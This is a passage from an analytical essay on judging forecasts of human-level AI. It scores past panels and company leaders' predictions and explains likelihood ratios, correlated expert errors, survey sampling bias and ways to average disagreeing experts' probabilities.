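The average of the three scored errors is 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% to everything. Leaving out the question about weapons would improve it to 0.14, which is why the collecting has to come before the scoring. The cancelled question would also have changed the average, to 0.23, if the rules had counted the removal of the persuasion category as "no rise". Three questions are far too few to judge anyone, especially when the same few models determined all the answers.

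Brier scores also don't reflect near misses in time. Metaculus' *Will an AI achieve >85% performance on the FrontierMath benchmark before 2026* resolved "No", and nine months later the best score was 94%. A forecaster who gave "Yes" a 90% chance gets the same bad score as if AI had taken another thirty years to pass 85%. When the question is about timing, it helps to also record how late the event was.

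### What the panels expected

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), in which 169 superforecasters and experts spent four months forecasting threats to humanity and trying to persuade each other. The participants made their last revisions on 31 October 2022 (Hadshar, *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines*), a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

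Outcomes are now known for 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports the probabilities each group had given to the actual results on four AI tests. Three of these are MATH (competition problems), MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long passages).

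| What happened | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI, the superforecasters by more. Brier scores make the difference look smaller than it is. On the Olympiad question, the superforecasters' error is 0.95 and the experts' is 0.84, although the experts thought the result nearly four times as likely. Likelihood ratios show the gap better. Dividing the experts' probability by the superforecasters' in each row and multiplying the four results gives a ratio of about 65 in favour of trusting the experts on AI tests.

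That figure would be right if the four tests were independent, but all four mostly measure how fast language models improved in the three years after the tournament. Treating them as a single test gives a ratio of about 3. The expert group was also small. One of the tournament's questions about AGI got answers from only five AI specialists.

The same forecasters were too optimistic about green technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median forecasts were $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from experts. Machines captured 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, while the superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. The superforecasters, who expected less progress than the experts, were therefore less accurate on AI and more accurate on climate. Over all the resolved questions, the two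 groups were about equally accurate.

Taken individually, neither superforecasters nor experts beat the simple rules of assuming that nothing changes or extending the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions concerned unlikely events, which didn't happen, or quantities that change slowly. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's, but it still didn't beat extending the trend.

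A later panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) made a similar error with more recent information. Between 20 November and 20 December 2025, FRI asked the panel to forecast the best AI score on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had already scored 33% by the time FRI published *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*.

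Todd, a member of the panel, puts the best score at the end of 2025 at 53%. The figures probably differ because LiveCodeBench Pro keeps adding problems, and FRI's 33% is for those from the third quarter of 2025. According to a reader's comment on FRI's page, that set had 15 hard problems and GPT-5.2 solved five. Each problem would therefore be worth almost seven points, and a model that solved eight would score 53%.

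Five successes in 15 attempts are compatible with a true success rate from about 12% to 62%. The panel's question will resolve at 33% or higher even if later models do worse on new problems, so luck can raise the result. The experts' forecasts were clearly too low under the question's rules, but 15 attempts are too few to show how much they misjudged the models' ability.

Todd reports other underestimates by the panel. Most members expected AI to complete three-hour tasks 80% of the time by the end of 2026, and it reached that level in April. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies had $100 billion by July. Todd's own forecast for the best FrontierMath score at the end of 2026 was 32%, which was higher than most. The best score was already 40% at the end of 2025 and was 94% by September 2026.

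He concludes that almost everyone underestimated AI. This is too broad, because the 421 people in the survey Epoch AI analysed were close on most tests and too optimistic on one.

| Test | Best score when the survey opened | Median forecast for the end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
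| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |

These participants found the survey through a newsletter and social media posts. They followed AI more closely than most people, and some had already seen o3's results. Half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Some expected companies to withhold high Cybench scores because strong hacking skills would attract scrutiny.

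Todd gives two reasons for his own low forecasts. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misread low scores. A rise from 2% to 4% is only two percentage points, but it roughly doubles the odds of solving a problem, as does a rise from 10% to 20%. A forecaster who expects another two-point rise will predict 6%, when the trend implies about 8%.

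The largest miss may be in mathematics. In a survey from December 2024, the median researcher expected AI to solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI claimed to have solved one. Mathematicians may need years to confirm the proof, so a careful scorer would leave the forecast open until they do. Todd had given such a result a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

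### Forecasters who grade themselves

Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that progress in 2025 ran at 65% of the pace predicted in *AI 2027*. They averaged the results within categories, such as revenue or computing power, and then across them. Different ways of doing this gave 58% to 66%. The individual predictions had a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The choice of average matters a great deal because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which had mostly grown as expected. Lifland and Kokotajlo prefer the lower figures because they are less uncertain about computing power than about what AI can do with it. That is a sensible reason, and the lower figures are also less flattering to their forecast.

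The scenario's detailed predictions had mixed results. It predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the score reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion, above the predicted $18 billion. Its valuation reached $500 billion in October, later than the predicted date of June.

The length of coding tasks that AI could complete grew at 1.04 times the pace predicted by a typical run of the model behind the scenario, but at 0.66 times the pace in the graph that readers saw, which contained a mistake. Forecasts are graded on their original wording, so the published forecast scores 0.66. The 1.04 figure still helps in deciding whether to trust the model.

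AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) raised the overall pace to 70–90%, but it also dropped older predictions from the calculation, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores. SWE-bench was among the worst misses, so part of the improvement may come from dropping those predictions. The team's biggest remaining error was in predicting public attention to AI, and they wonder whether they chose the wrong survey to measure it. Some of the scenario's events for mid-2026 haven't happened, such as the Chinese government merging the country's AI projects.

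The State of AI Report (2026) graded its ten predictions from 2025 as two hits, five partial hits and three misses. It never edits a prediction after publication and gives a reason for every grade, so readers can check the grades. Some look generous. A prediction that the Supreme Court would strike down an order by President Trump banning state AI laws earned a partial hit, though the Court had made no such ruling. Another, that opposition to data centres would sway certain elections in 2026, earned a partial hit before the November elections took place.

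An older grade is harder to defend. In 2021 the State of AI Report predicted that small models would match the best score on an image-recognition test, 90.88%, with a tenth of the parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). It counted the prediction as correct because a model scored 89.53% with about a fifth of the parameters, though that missed both the predicted score and the predicted size.

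Timing explains many of the misses. In 2023 the team predicted that somebody would spend over $1 billion training a single model within a year. They marked this as a miss and now describe it as overtaken by events. Their results also vary by subject. In a July 2026 count that gave half credit for partial hits, they scored 75% on what AI companies and their customers would do, and 38% on both investment and geopolitics, which had only four predictions each.

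### Targets and claims from company leaders

A target is what somebody will try to achieve, which may differ from what they expect to happen. Managers often set targets that they have only an even chance of meeting, because a demanding date makes people work faster. In October 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced internal goals of an automated research "intern" by September 2026 and a full automated researcher by March 2028. He added that the company might totally fail, so these dates were not confident predictions.

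OpenAI declared the first goal met in September 2026. *Research acceleration* defines an intern as a system that, under human direction, does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Whether OpenAI's agents qualify depends on how much direction an intern is allowed, and the company judged this itself, using measurements that outsiders can't check. The announcement is decent evidence that its agents had become more useful, but weaker evidence that the company can predict when it will reach the much harder goal of an automated researcher.

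Other statements by leaders were plainly forecasts. In March 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. The AI Forecast Ledger, which uses AI models to check its verdicts, lists that as missed. Anthropic came close to that share in its own code some months later. Observer (2026) reports that Boris Cherny, who runs Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code, said in January 2026 that AI generated "pretty much 100%" of the company's code. But Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) said that Claude had written over 80% of the code merged into the company's products and systems in May.

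Cherny may have been rounding up, or counting code differently. The later figure is more believable because it comes from a count, and because Anthropic had no reason to understate it. Neither number is much evidence about other companies, which probably use AI less for programming than Anthropic, which makes Claude.

Altman wrote in January 2025 that the first AI agents might "join the workforce" that year and materially change what companies produce. The Ledger lists this as missed too, which is fair for most work but harsh for programming. According to Lifland and Kokotajlo, Claude Code was earning at a rate of over $500 million a year by September 2025. But OpenAI struggled to find users for its everyday-task agents, and Observer describes the results of a shopping trial with Walmart as underwhelming. Elon Musk's claim that AI would probably be smarter than any single human by the end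 of 2025 had no comparable partial success.

Todd's rule of thumb is that when company leaders said something would happen in six months, it took six to 18. He gives the rule only for six months, so anyone applying it to a longer period has to choose between allowing up to three times as long and allowing up to an extra year. The table shows the latest date under each reading.

| Claim | Leader's deadline | With a year added | With the time tripled | Position in November 2026 |
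|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, March 2025: AI writes 90% of code | September 2025 | September 2026 | September 2026 | Over 80% at Anthropic in May |
| Altman, January 2025: agents join the workforce | End of 2025 | End of 2026 | End of 2027 | Arguably true in programming |
| Musk, March 2024: AI smarter than any human | End of 2025 | End of 2026 | Mid-2029 | Not met |
| OpenAI, October 2025: automated research intern | September 2026 | September 2027 | Mid-2028 | Met, by OpenAI's measurements |
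| Amodei, January 2026: AI does most software engineering | January 2027 | January 2028 | January 2029 | Open |

The rule works tolerably well for the two claims about programming made in early 2025, if the reader accepts results from the most enthusiastic users. Tripling the time in Musk's claim postpones any verdict until 2029, which makes the rule very hard to refute. Five well-known statements also can't confirm the rule, because leaders make many others that people forget.

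The two readings give very different dates for OpenAI's automated researcher. Adding a year to the target gives March 2029, while tripling the time from the announcement to the target gives January 2033. Adding a year assumes that leaders are late by about the same amount however far ahead they predict. Most large projects run late in proportion to their length, so January 2033 is the safer outer limit.

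### How an interest weakens a claim

Company leaders have reasons to name early dates whatever they believe, because early dates attract investors, staff and government attention. An early date from them is therefore weaker evidence that human-level AI will arrive by then.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a laboratory head with nothing to gain would name a near date 60% of the time if the date is right and 20% of the time if it is wrong. Her statement has a likelihood ratio of 3. Now suppose there is also a chance s that commercial pressure decides what she says, in which case she names the near date regardless. The ratio becomes:

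likelihood ratio = (s + (1 − s) × 0.6) ÷ (s + (1 − s) × 0.2)

If s is 0.5, the ratio is 0.8 ÷ 0.6, or 1.33. A reader who starts at 10% should then move to about 13%, compared with 25% if she had no interest. If s is 0.9, the ratio is 1.04, and her statement should barely change the reader's estimate.

No value of s brings the ratio below 1, because pressure that is equally strong whether the date is right or wrong can only make the claim less informative. The claim would count against the date only if the pressure were stronger when the date is wrong. That could happen if a company's research had stalled and it talked up its prospects to raise money it needed. A critic who thinks this is happening should provide evidence that the company is in that position.

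The discount applies only to statements that serve the speaker's interest. In the example with s at 0.5, the laboratory head has a 20% chance of declining to name a near date if the date is right and a 40% chance if it is wrong. This 1 to 2 ratio would be the same without pressure, so a leader who pushes a date back deserves as much weight as a disinterested person with the same knowledge.

Investors and sceptics can have a stake in forecasts, as company heads do. Benaich has invested in AI companies since 2013, and his report predicts "AGI 2027". Sceptics who have founded companies to pursue other methods gain if investors lose faith in language models. Sarma and colleagues recommend that forecasting institutions be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict.

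They also treat investment in AI as a real signal, since investors are making informed bets with something to lose. Spending is harder to fake than talk, but a company can justify a new data centre by the customers it already has, so the spending shows confidence in demand for AI more than in any date for AGI.

### Whether accuracy on benchmarks carries over

The evidence so far suggests that how well someone predicted last year's test scores is a weak guide to how well they will predict human-level AI. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between people's accuracy on the resolved questions and their views on long-term risks. The survey of 421 people allows a more direct comparison because it covered arrival dates. Those who expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030 scored about the same as those who expected it later,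 and the second group's very slight advantage could easily be due to chance.

Forecasters can agree on how AI will score on benchmarks but disagree about what the scores mean. Epoch AI contrasts Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*, with Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize who has argued that AGI is decades away. A central difference between them is how closely they think benchmarks track progress towards human-level AI. Both could therefore predict next year's FrontierMath score perfectly and be no closer to agreeing on a date.

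The time span is another problem. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues found that superforecasters could distinguish what would happen from what wouldn't as well at 300 days as ordinary forecasters could at 60. But a forecast for 2050 covers a period almost 30 times as long as 300 days. Hadshar cautions that there is limited evidence that superforecasters' skill extends to technical subjects, long periods or events unlike those of the past. The same doubt applies to the AI systems that took first, second and fifth place in the Metaculus Cup in September 2026, because they too were scored on questions that resolve within months.

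Short-range results can still discredit particular reasons for a date. The tournament's participants argued for later dates partly because gains from scaling might stop and developers might run out of training data. Three more years of rapid improvement count against both arguments, at least as near-term obstacles. Participants also argued that it is hard to make a system generalise, and high scores on tests that developers train for are much weaker evidence against that. Anyone who relies on the superforecasters' estimate of a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists should find out which of these arguments it depended on.

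If a panel has underestimated progress on benchmarks, that is a reason to move its dates for human-level AI somewhat earlier, but nobody can tell how much earlier from test scores alone. FRI's experts expected a score of 33% on LiveCodeBench Pro in five years, and a model reached it within a few months. Shortening their median AGI timeline by the same factor would be a mistake, because it would put AGI in the past.

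### Revenue, jobs and public concern

Participants in the survey that Epoch AI analysed underestimated AI companies' revenue and overestimated public concern about technology. Their median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025 was $16 billion, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. They expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, and about 0.6% did.

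Part of the error in the revenue forecasts came from the survey, which gave participants a months-old starting figure of $4.7 billion. The true figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Many participants expected revenue to double or triple in a year. Tripling the correct figure would have given $19.2 billion, but revenue grew 4.8-fold. Even *AI 2027* underestimated revenue. Todd notes that it had the largest AI company earning at a rate of $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic's rate was around $65 billion. His own median forecast of $225 billion for all the leading companies at the end of 2026 may prove too high.

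The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has said that models become more impressive as fast as people with short timelines predict, but more useful only as fast as people with long timelines predict. Shopping by AI agents fits that description, though revenue doesn't. The State of AI Report predicted that a major retailer would report that AI agents made more than 5% of its online purchases, and it found no retailer that had.

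Test scores can jump on the day a company releases a model. Revenue can rise within weeks as customers sign up. Employment changes more slowly because firms have to reorganise work. AI companies can also grow a lot before the change shows up in national figures. By July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were together earning $100 billion a year, which is about a third of 1% of American GDP.

Most forecasters expected no large effect on GDP or employment by 2026, and Todd says they have been right. This is weak evidence of forecasting skill, since "no change" is usually a good forecast for anything that changes slowly. It is also weak evidence about when human-level AI will arrive, because even Todd, who argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, expected most of the economy to carry on much as normal for a while.

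## Reading disagreement among experts

Track records narrow the choice between forecasters only a little, so a reader still has to decide how to interpret expert forecasts that differ by decades. Some of these experts answered different questions and others relied on the same evidence, and averaging their dates hides both problems.

### The main forecasts

The AI Impacts survey has the largest sample, with 1,580 researchers. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance of machines doing every task by 2042. They answered in December 2024, before the models of 2025 and 2026 came out.

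The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) surveyed its panel between 20 April and 11 May 2026. Assuming that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, the experts' median date for that agreement was 2050, and the median expert gave a 25% chance of it happening by 2039.

GovAI's much-quoted paper from September 2026, *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, gives no date for human-level AI, but it states that "some experts think" AI could fully automate AI research within the next few years. An intelligence explosion is a feedback loop in which AI helps to build better AI, so that years of progress take months or less. The paper's authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark.

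The researchers who called for state control before a possible "intelligence explosion" signed in a personal capacity, according to InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026). They also noted that limited hardware, work that is hard to automate, or diminishing returns to research could prevent the explosion. A Korean news report, *AI가 AI 개발하는 시대⋯석학들 "지능 폭발, 인류 위협"* (정, 2026), counts 22 authors and says they think AI could, within two years, do most AI research projects that take months. Their signatures are good evidence that they want governments to prepare, but much weaker evidence for any particular date.

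The forecasts with the earliest dates are also the most recent. On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027. This is roughly AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. Nine days later, Croxton (2026) reported in *‘I was seriously wrong’* that experts now thought superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as 2027.

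| Who | When they answered | Goal | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts' 1,580 researchers | December 2024 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | 50% by 2042 |
| FRI's experts | April–May 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | 50% by 2050, if before 2100 |
| FRI's superforecasters | April–May 2026 | The same | 50% by 2047, if before 2100 |
| Hinton, Bengio and colleagues | September 2026 | AI fully automates AI research | "Next few years", according to "some experts" |
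| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | AI can automate all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028, if nobody deliberately slows down |

### Finding the source of a disagreement

Experts who disagree often make broad arguments that don't address each other. Armstrong and colleagues recommend looking for the unstated assumptions on each side, including ones the experts don't know they are making. Once readers know what the dispute is about, they can more easily judge whether either expert knows much about it.

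| Why experts may differ | How to find out | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| They define the goal differently | Ask them about the same scorable claim | Convert one forecast, or keep the two apart |
| They have seen different evidence | Ask what each has seen that the other hasn't | Combine the evidence before setting a probability |
| They started from different probabilities | Ask what each would have said without the evidence | Choose one starting probability and apply each expert's likelihood ratio |
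| They disagree about missing ideas | Ask for a probability with and without a missing idea | Decide how likely it is that known methods are enough |

The gap between the researchers' 2042 and the panel's 2050 shows why definitions are worth checking first. The researchers' goal includes physical work and requires machines to be cheaper than people, while the panel's covers only non-physical tasks and allows the AI to cost up to five times as much as a person. The panel's goal therefore looks easier, and its members answered 16 months later, after rapid progress, yet they gave the later date. They had to allow time for a company to sell the system and for most of the panel to be convinced, which may add a few years, but overall the definitions make the gap more puzzling.

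Another of the panel's answers helps to explain its late dates. FRI asked when AI would complete eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time, and the median expert said 2030. When the survey opened, the best model managed an hour and a half, which is 2.4 doublings short. If this measure doubles every 89 to 196 days, as METR found for its 50% time horizon, AI will reach eight hours between November 2026 and August 2027. The median expert must have expected progress to slow down a lot or put little trust in the trend. Anyone who thinks the trend will continue for another year therefore has a specific reason to disagree with the panel.

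Different starting probabilities are harder to spot because the experts may agree about everything else. Suppose two experts both think today's AI capabilities give a likelihood ratio of 10 in favour of AGI by the end of 2030. One starts from the 1.1% based on counting years of research, and the other from the 4.4% based on counting computation. They end up at 10% and 32%. Averaging these gives 21%, but a reader would do better to decide which starting probability is right.

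Researchers can isolate differences in interpretation by asking everyone to assume the same hypothetical evidence, since any remaining disagreement can't be about the facts. METR (2025) tried this with FRI in a pilot survey that asked eight experts on AI forecasting and ten superforecasters how fast AI progress would become under several hypothetical conditions.

Even if we knew which expert to trust, a lot of uncertainty would remain. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that disagreement between the experts on FRI's panel accounted for about half the variation in their forecasts, across all questions. The other half came from each expert's own uncertainty. If the combined forecasts for an event had a standard deviation of 20 years, knowing which expert to trust would reduce it only to about 14 years.

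### When experts judge well

In *Competence in Experts* (1992), the psychologist James Shanteau asked why some professions judge better than others. Weather forecasters, livestock judges and chess masters did well in the research he reviewed, while clinical psychologists, parole officers and stockbrokers did badly. He thought much of the difference came from the kind of task each profession faced.

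| Experts tend to judge well when | Does this hold for dates of human-level AI? |
|---|---|
| The same task keeps coming up | No |
| They soon learn whether they were right | No, it may take decades |
| The thing they judge doesn't change much | No, methods and models change within months |
| They agree on what to look at | No |
| They judge things, not human behaviour | Partly, since dates also depend on investors and governments |
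| They can use objective analysis | Partly, since trends exist but nobody knows the finishing point |
| They can break the problem into parts | Yes |

The last row suggests a way around the problems in the other rows. A chip engineer who forecasts next year's chips finds out every year whether the forecast was right. A machine-learning researcher can say whether a training method is still improving. Neither has any special knowledge of how much money investors will provide in 2029, so a reader can rely on each expert for one part of the calculation and look elsewhere for the rest. This can also help readers avoid giving too much weight to famous people's forecasts. Armstrong and colleagues expect prominent physicists, chief executives and historians to be no more accurate about AI than anyone else, however good they are in their own fields.

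In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman asked how a novice who can't judge a subject directly could choose between two experts who disagree. The novice can look at the two experts' arguments, credentials, interests and past records, and at how many other experts are on each side.

Goldman thought experts' past records might be the most useful evidence for judging whom to trust. Someone who can't follow the mathematics of astronomy can still see whether an eclipse happens on the predicted day. For human-level AI, this test is mostly unavailable, and credentials don't help much either.

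Arguments are more useful here than in many technical fields because much of the dispute involves arithmetic that an outsider can repeat. Even when a novice can't check a claim, she can notice whether an expert answers the best objection to it. Abram Demski responded well to an objection in his debate with Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, when he accepted that one of his arguments had failed and offered a different one. Goldman concedes, however, that a smooth debater can look better than he is.

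Checking interests is also useful, for evaluators as well as companies. METR takes no money from AI laboratories, but it needs their permission to study them. Mother Jones reports that Anthropic offered a job to one co-author of METR's November report during the project. The co-author declined, and METR has since changed its rules to require anyone who receives such an offer to step aside. METR has also acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. These facts are a reason to want a second group to repeat the work, though they don't show that METR's findings are wrong.

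### Ten experts and one chart

Counting how many experts hold each view is the most popular of Goldman's tests and the easiest to misuse. He describes a follower who believes whatever a guru believes. The follower would agree whether the guru was right or wrong, so the follower's agreement is no extra evidence that the guru is right.

Experts who think for themselves can have the same problem if they share their evidence. Suppose ten experts each start at 10%, read the same chart, which has a likelihood ratio of 3, and move to 25%. A reader who treats their forecasts as independent evidence will apply that ratio ten times and end up above 99.9%, even though all ten experts have seen all the evidence and say 25%. The additional experts do add something if each has checked the chart for mistakes and found none, because that makes a mistake less likely.

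Several people in AI reconsidered their timelines in November 2026. Eli Lifland's median for a superhuman AI researcher moved from about 2030 to 2027, according to thezvi, who also lists the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano among those who reconsidered. Lifland and colleagues say the biggest single source of their revision was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which concluded that AI progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed, mostly because of AI. The people involved also know each other well. Christiano, who sits on OpenAI's board, is married to METR's Ajeya Cotra.

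None of the experts who relied on METR's report could fully check it, because Anthropic had redacted some of the evidence. METR disclosed that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). If METR misread the evidence, the experts who relied on its report have all repeated the same mistake.

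Methods can depend on each other too. Lifland and colleagues extrapolated in several ways, and most of the results fall in 2027 or 2028, but this agreement is less impressive than it looks. One method keeps only the runs of their model that match METR's estimate, another extends Anthropic's own chart of how much research it has automated, and a third extends workers' reports of how much AI helps them. Such reports can be very optimistic. Anthropic staff using the company's best internal model rated themselves, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to the Indian Express.

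The report also surprised the people who changed their forecasts most. Lifland and colleagues estimate that it implies AI is speeding up progress 1.7-fold. Three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. If METR's finding is nine times as likely when the speed-up is real as when it isn't, someone who started at 4% should move to 27%. To reach 80%, the finding would have to be 96 times as likely, which is hard to justify with redacted evidence.

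They may have started too low. Zvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic had already estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5-fold six weeks before METR's report. Zvi himself updated only a little, and puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

Data from another company are stronger evidence than another interpretation of the same report. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, which relies on company records of real work, notes that many famous forecasts share METR's concept and data. Later in November, OpenAI published research with richer data than METR's report. According to Mother Jones, it found only a small increase, on a similar measure, in how fast OpenAI's models were improving. This doesn't refute METR's result, because Anthropic may have sped up more, but it makes a general doubling across the industry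 less likely.

A standard formula from statistics shows how quickly shared errors reduce the value of a crowd. If n experts are equally accurate, and the correlation between any two experts' errors is r, then:

number of independent experts they are worth = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

If the correlation between experts' errors is 0.5, ten experts provide only about as much information as 1.8 independent ones. Even a correlation of 0.1 would reduce the 1,580 researchers in AI Impacts' survey to the equivalent of about ten. Nobody has measured this correlation for forecasts of human-level AI, but people who attend the same conferences and use the same models surely share some errors.

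### Who ends up in the sample

A survey can also mislead because of who answers it. Suppose 30% of researchers expect human-level AI soon and 70% don't. If the first group is more interested in the subject, 20% of them might reply, compared with 10% of the others. Out of 10,000 invitations, 600 replies would come from people who expect it soon and 700 from people who don't. So 46% of replies would predict human-level AI soon, and inviting ten times as many people wouldn't correct the bias.

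In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, most groups of researchers replied at similar rates, which is some evidence that the respondents were representative. But surveyors can compare response rates only by traits they know for nonrespondents, such as where they work, and they don't know nonrespondents' views on AGI.

Samples can also change between surveys. AI Impacts recruited about 700 people through two conferences in 2022, and 2,778 through six conferences and journals in 2023. The median forecast for when machines could do every task moved 13 years earlier between the two surveys. Some of that change could have come from asking different people.

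FRI can avoid this problem by following individuals. It asked 264 experts and superforecasters twice, nine months apart, how important AI would be by 2040, on a ten-level scale where electricity is level 8 and agriculture is level 9. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06, but 15% of the participants moved up by more than one level and 11% moved down by more than one. Well-informed people had moved in opposite directions after nine months of the same news, which is hard to explain by evidence alone.

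### Averaging 2%, 20% and 70%

Suppose three experts give human-level AI a 2%, 20% and 70% chance of arriving by some date. They are forecasting the same milestone, and the reader has no reason to trust one more than another. The simple average is about 31%.

The alternative is to average the log-odds, which are the logarithms of the odds. This is the same as multiplying the three odds and taking the cube root:

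(2/98 × 20/80 × 70/30)^(1/3) = (1/84)^(1/3) = 0.228

Odds of 0.228 to 1 equal a probability of 19%. The two methods differ mainly in how they treat extreme answers, which becomes clear if the lowest forecast is changed from 2% to 0.1%.

| Method | With 2%, 20% and 70% | With 0.1%, 20% and 70% |
|---|---|---|
| Average of probabilities | 31% | 30% |
| Average of log-odds | 19% | 8% |
| Median | 20% | 20% |

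The simple average is right when one expert has the correct picture of the situation and the reader can't tell which. The expert who says 2% might believe that human-level AI needs two more ideas, while the one who says 70% might believe that known methods are enough. If each of the three experts has a one in three chance of being right, the rules of probability give a combined forecast of 31%. An expert who lowers a forecast from "very unlikely" to "almost impossible" barely changes this result, because the other two pictures are as likely as before.

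Averaging log-odds makes sense when the experts understand the problem in the same way but disagree about how strong the evidence is. If one expert overrates the evidence by a factor of three and another underrates it by the same factor, their errors cancel in the log-odds, because one has multiplied the odds by three and the other has divided them by three. The method also gives extreme answers a lot of weight, which is appropriate only if the experts have good grounds for them. If a single expert says 0%, the result is 0% whatever the others think.

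Averaging experts' forecasts is wrong when their evidence is independent, because their likelihood ratios should be multiplied. If two experts both started at 10% and a separate discovery moved each to 25%, someone who knows both discoveries should be at 50%, but any average of their forecasts would give 25%.

Much of the disagreement about human-level AI is over which overall view is right, so the simple average seems the better default. It should average the experts' probabilities for a fixed year rather than their predicted dates. If one expert is confident of 2028 and another of 2060, the average date is 2044, which neither expects.

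### Suspending judgement or keeping a wide range

Disagreement among experts is a poor reason for an outsider to ignore the subject or have no opinion, because governments and firms still have to make decisions about it. But when experts differ this much and no test reliably picks out the best one, an outsider has little basis for claiming to know that the probability is 19% and not 31%.

Often a rough range is enough for the decision. Preparing for an event is worthwhile, on average, if its probability is above a break-even point:

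break-even probability = cost of preparing ÷ loss that preparing would avoid

If a government can spend £1 million to avoid a loss of £100 million, the break-even probability is 1%, so the experts who say 2%, 20% and 70% should all support the spending. If preparing costs £40 million, the break-even probability is 40%, and only the expert who says 70% should support it. Resolving the disagreement matters when the estimates fall on both sides of the break-even probability, and paying for better evidence then makes sense. Sarma and colleagues note that defence planners similarly prepare for plausible, serious events without first agreeing how probable they are.

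The other common conclusion is that a reader should spread their probability over a wide range that includes early dates. Simple averaging supports this. If a group gives human-level AI by some date a 50% chance, a reader who thinks the group has a 10% chance of being right must put the probability at 5% or more. To go below 1%, the reader would have to give the group less than a 2% chance of being right. That is very confident, given how poorly the available tests separate good forecasters of AI from bad ones.

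Disagreement among forecasters doesn't by itself justify a wide range of dates. Astrologers' disagreement about next year, for example, is no reason to spread probability across their predictions. A forecaster deserves weight if their arguments hold up when checked, they have access to relevant evidence, or they have a record of success on related questions. Experts can also all be wrong in the same direction, so human-level AI may arrive earlier or later than any of them predicts.

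A wide range must also include late dates. After METR's report, thezvi warned that it is bad to have a plan that needs AI to arrive after 2027 or one that fails if AI takes longer. Daniel Kokotajlo's public statements show how quickly a forecast can change. In January 2026, The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* quoted him as saying that progress seemed somewhat slower than in *AI 2027* and that his own prediction was now "around 2030". By November he expected an intelligence explosion in 2027, so anyone who had planned around his January date would have had to start again.

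On Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander gives separate probabilities for two steps. He gives a 25% chance that AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs will arrive by 2027. In *My AI Opinions*, he estimates how long it will then take to reach AI that is smarter than the top human geniuses in 90% of fields, with a 25% chance of less than a year, a 50% chance of less than four, and a 75% chance of less than ten.

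## A worked assessment and how to revise it

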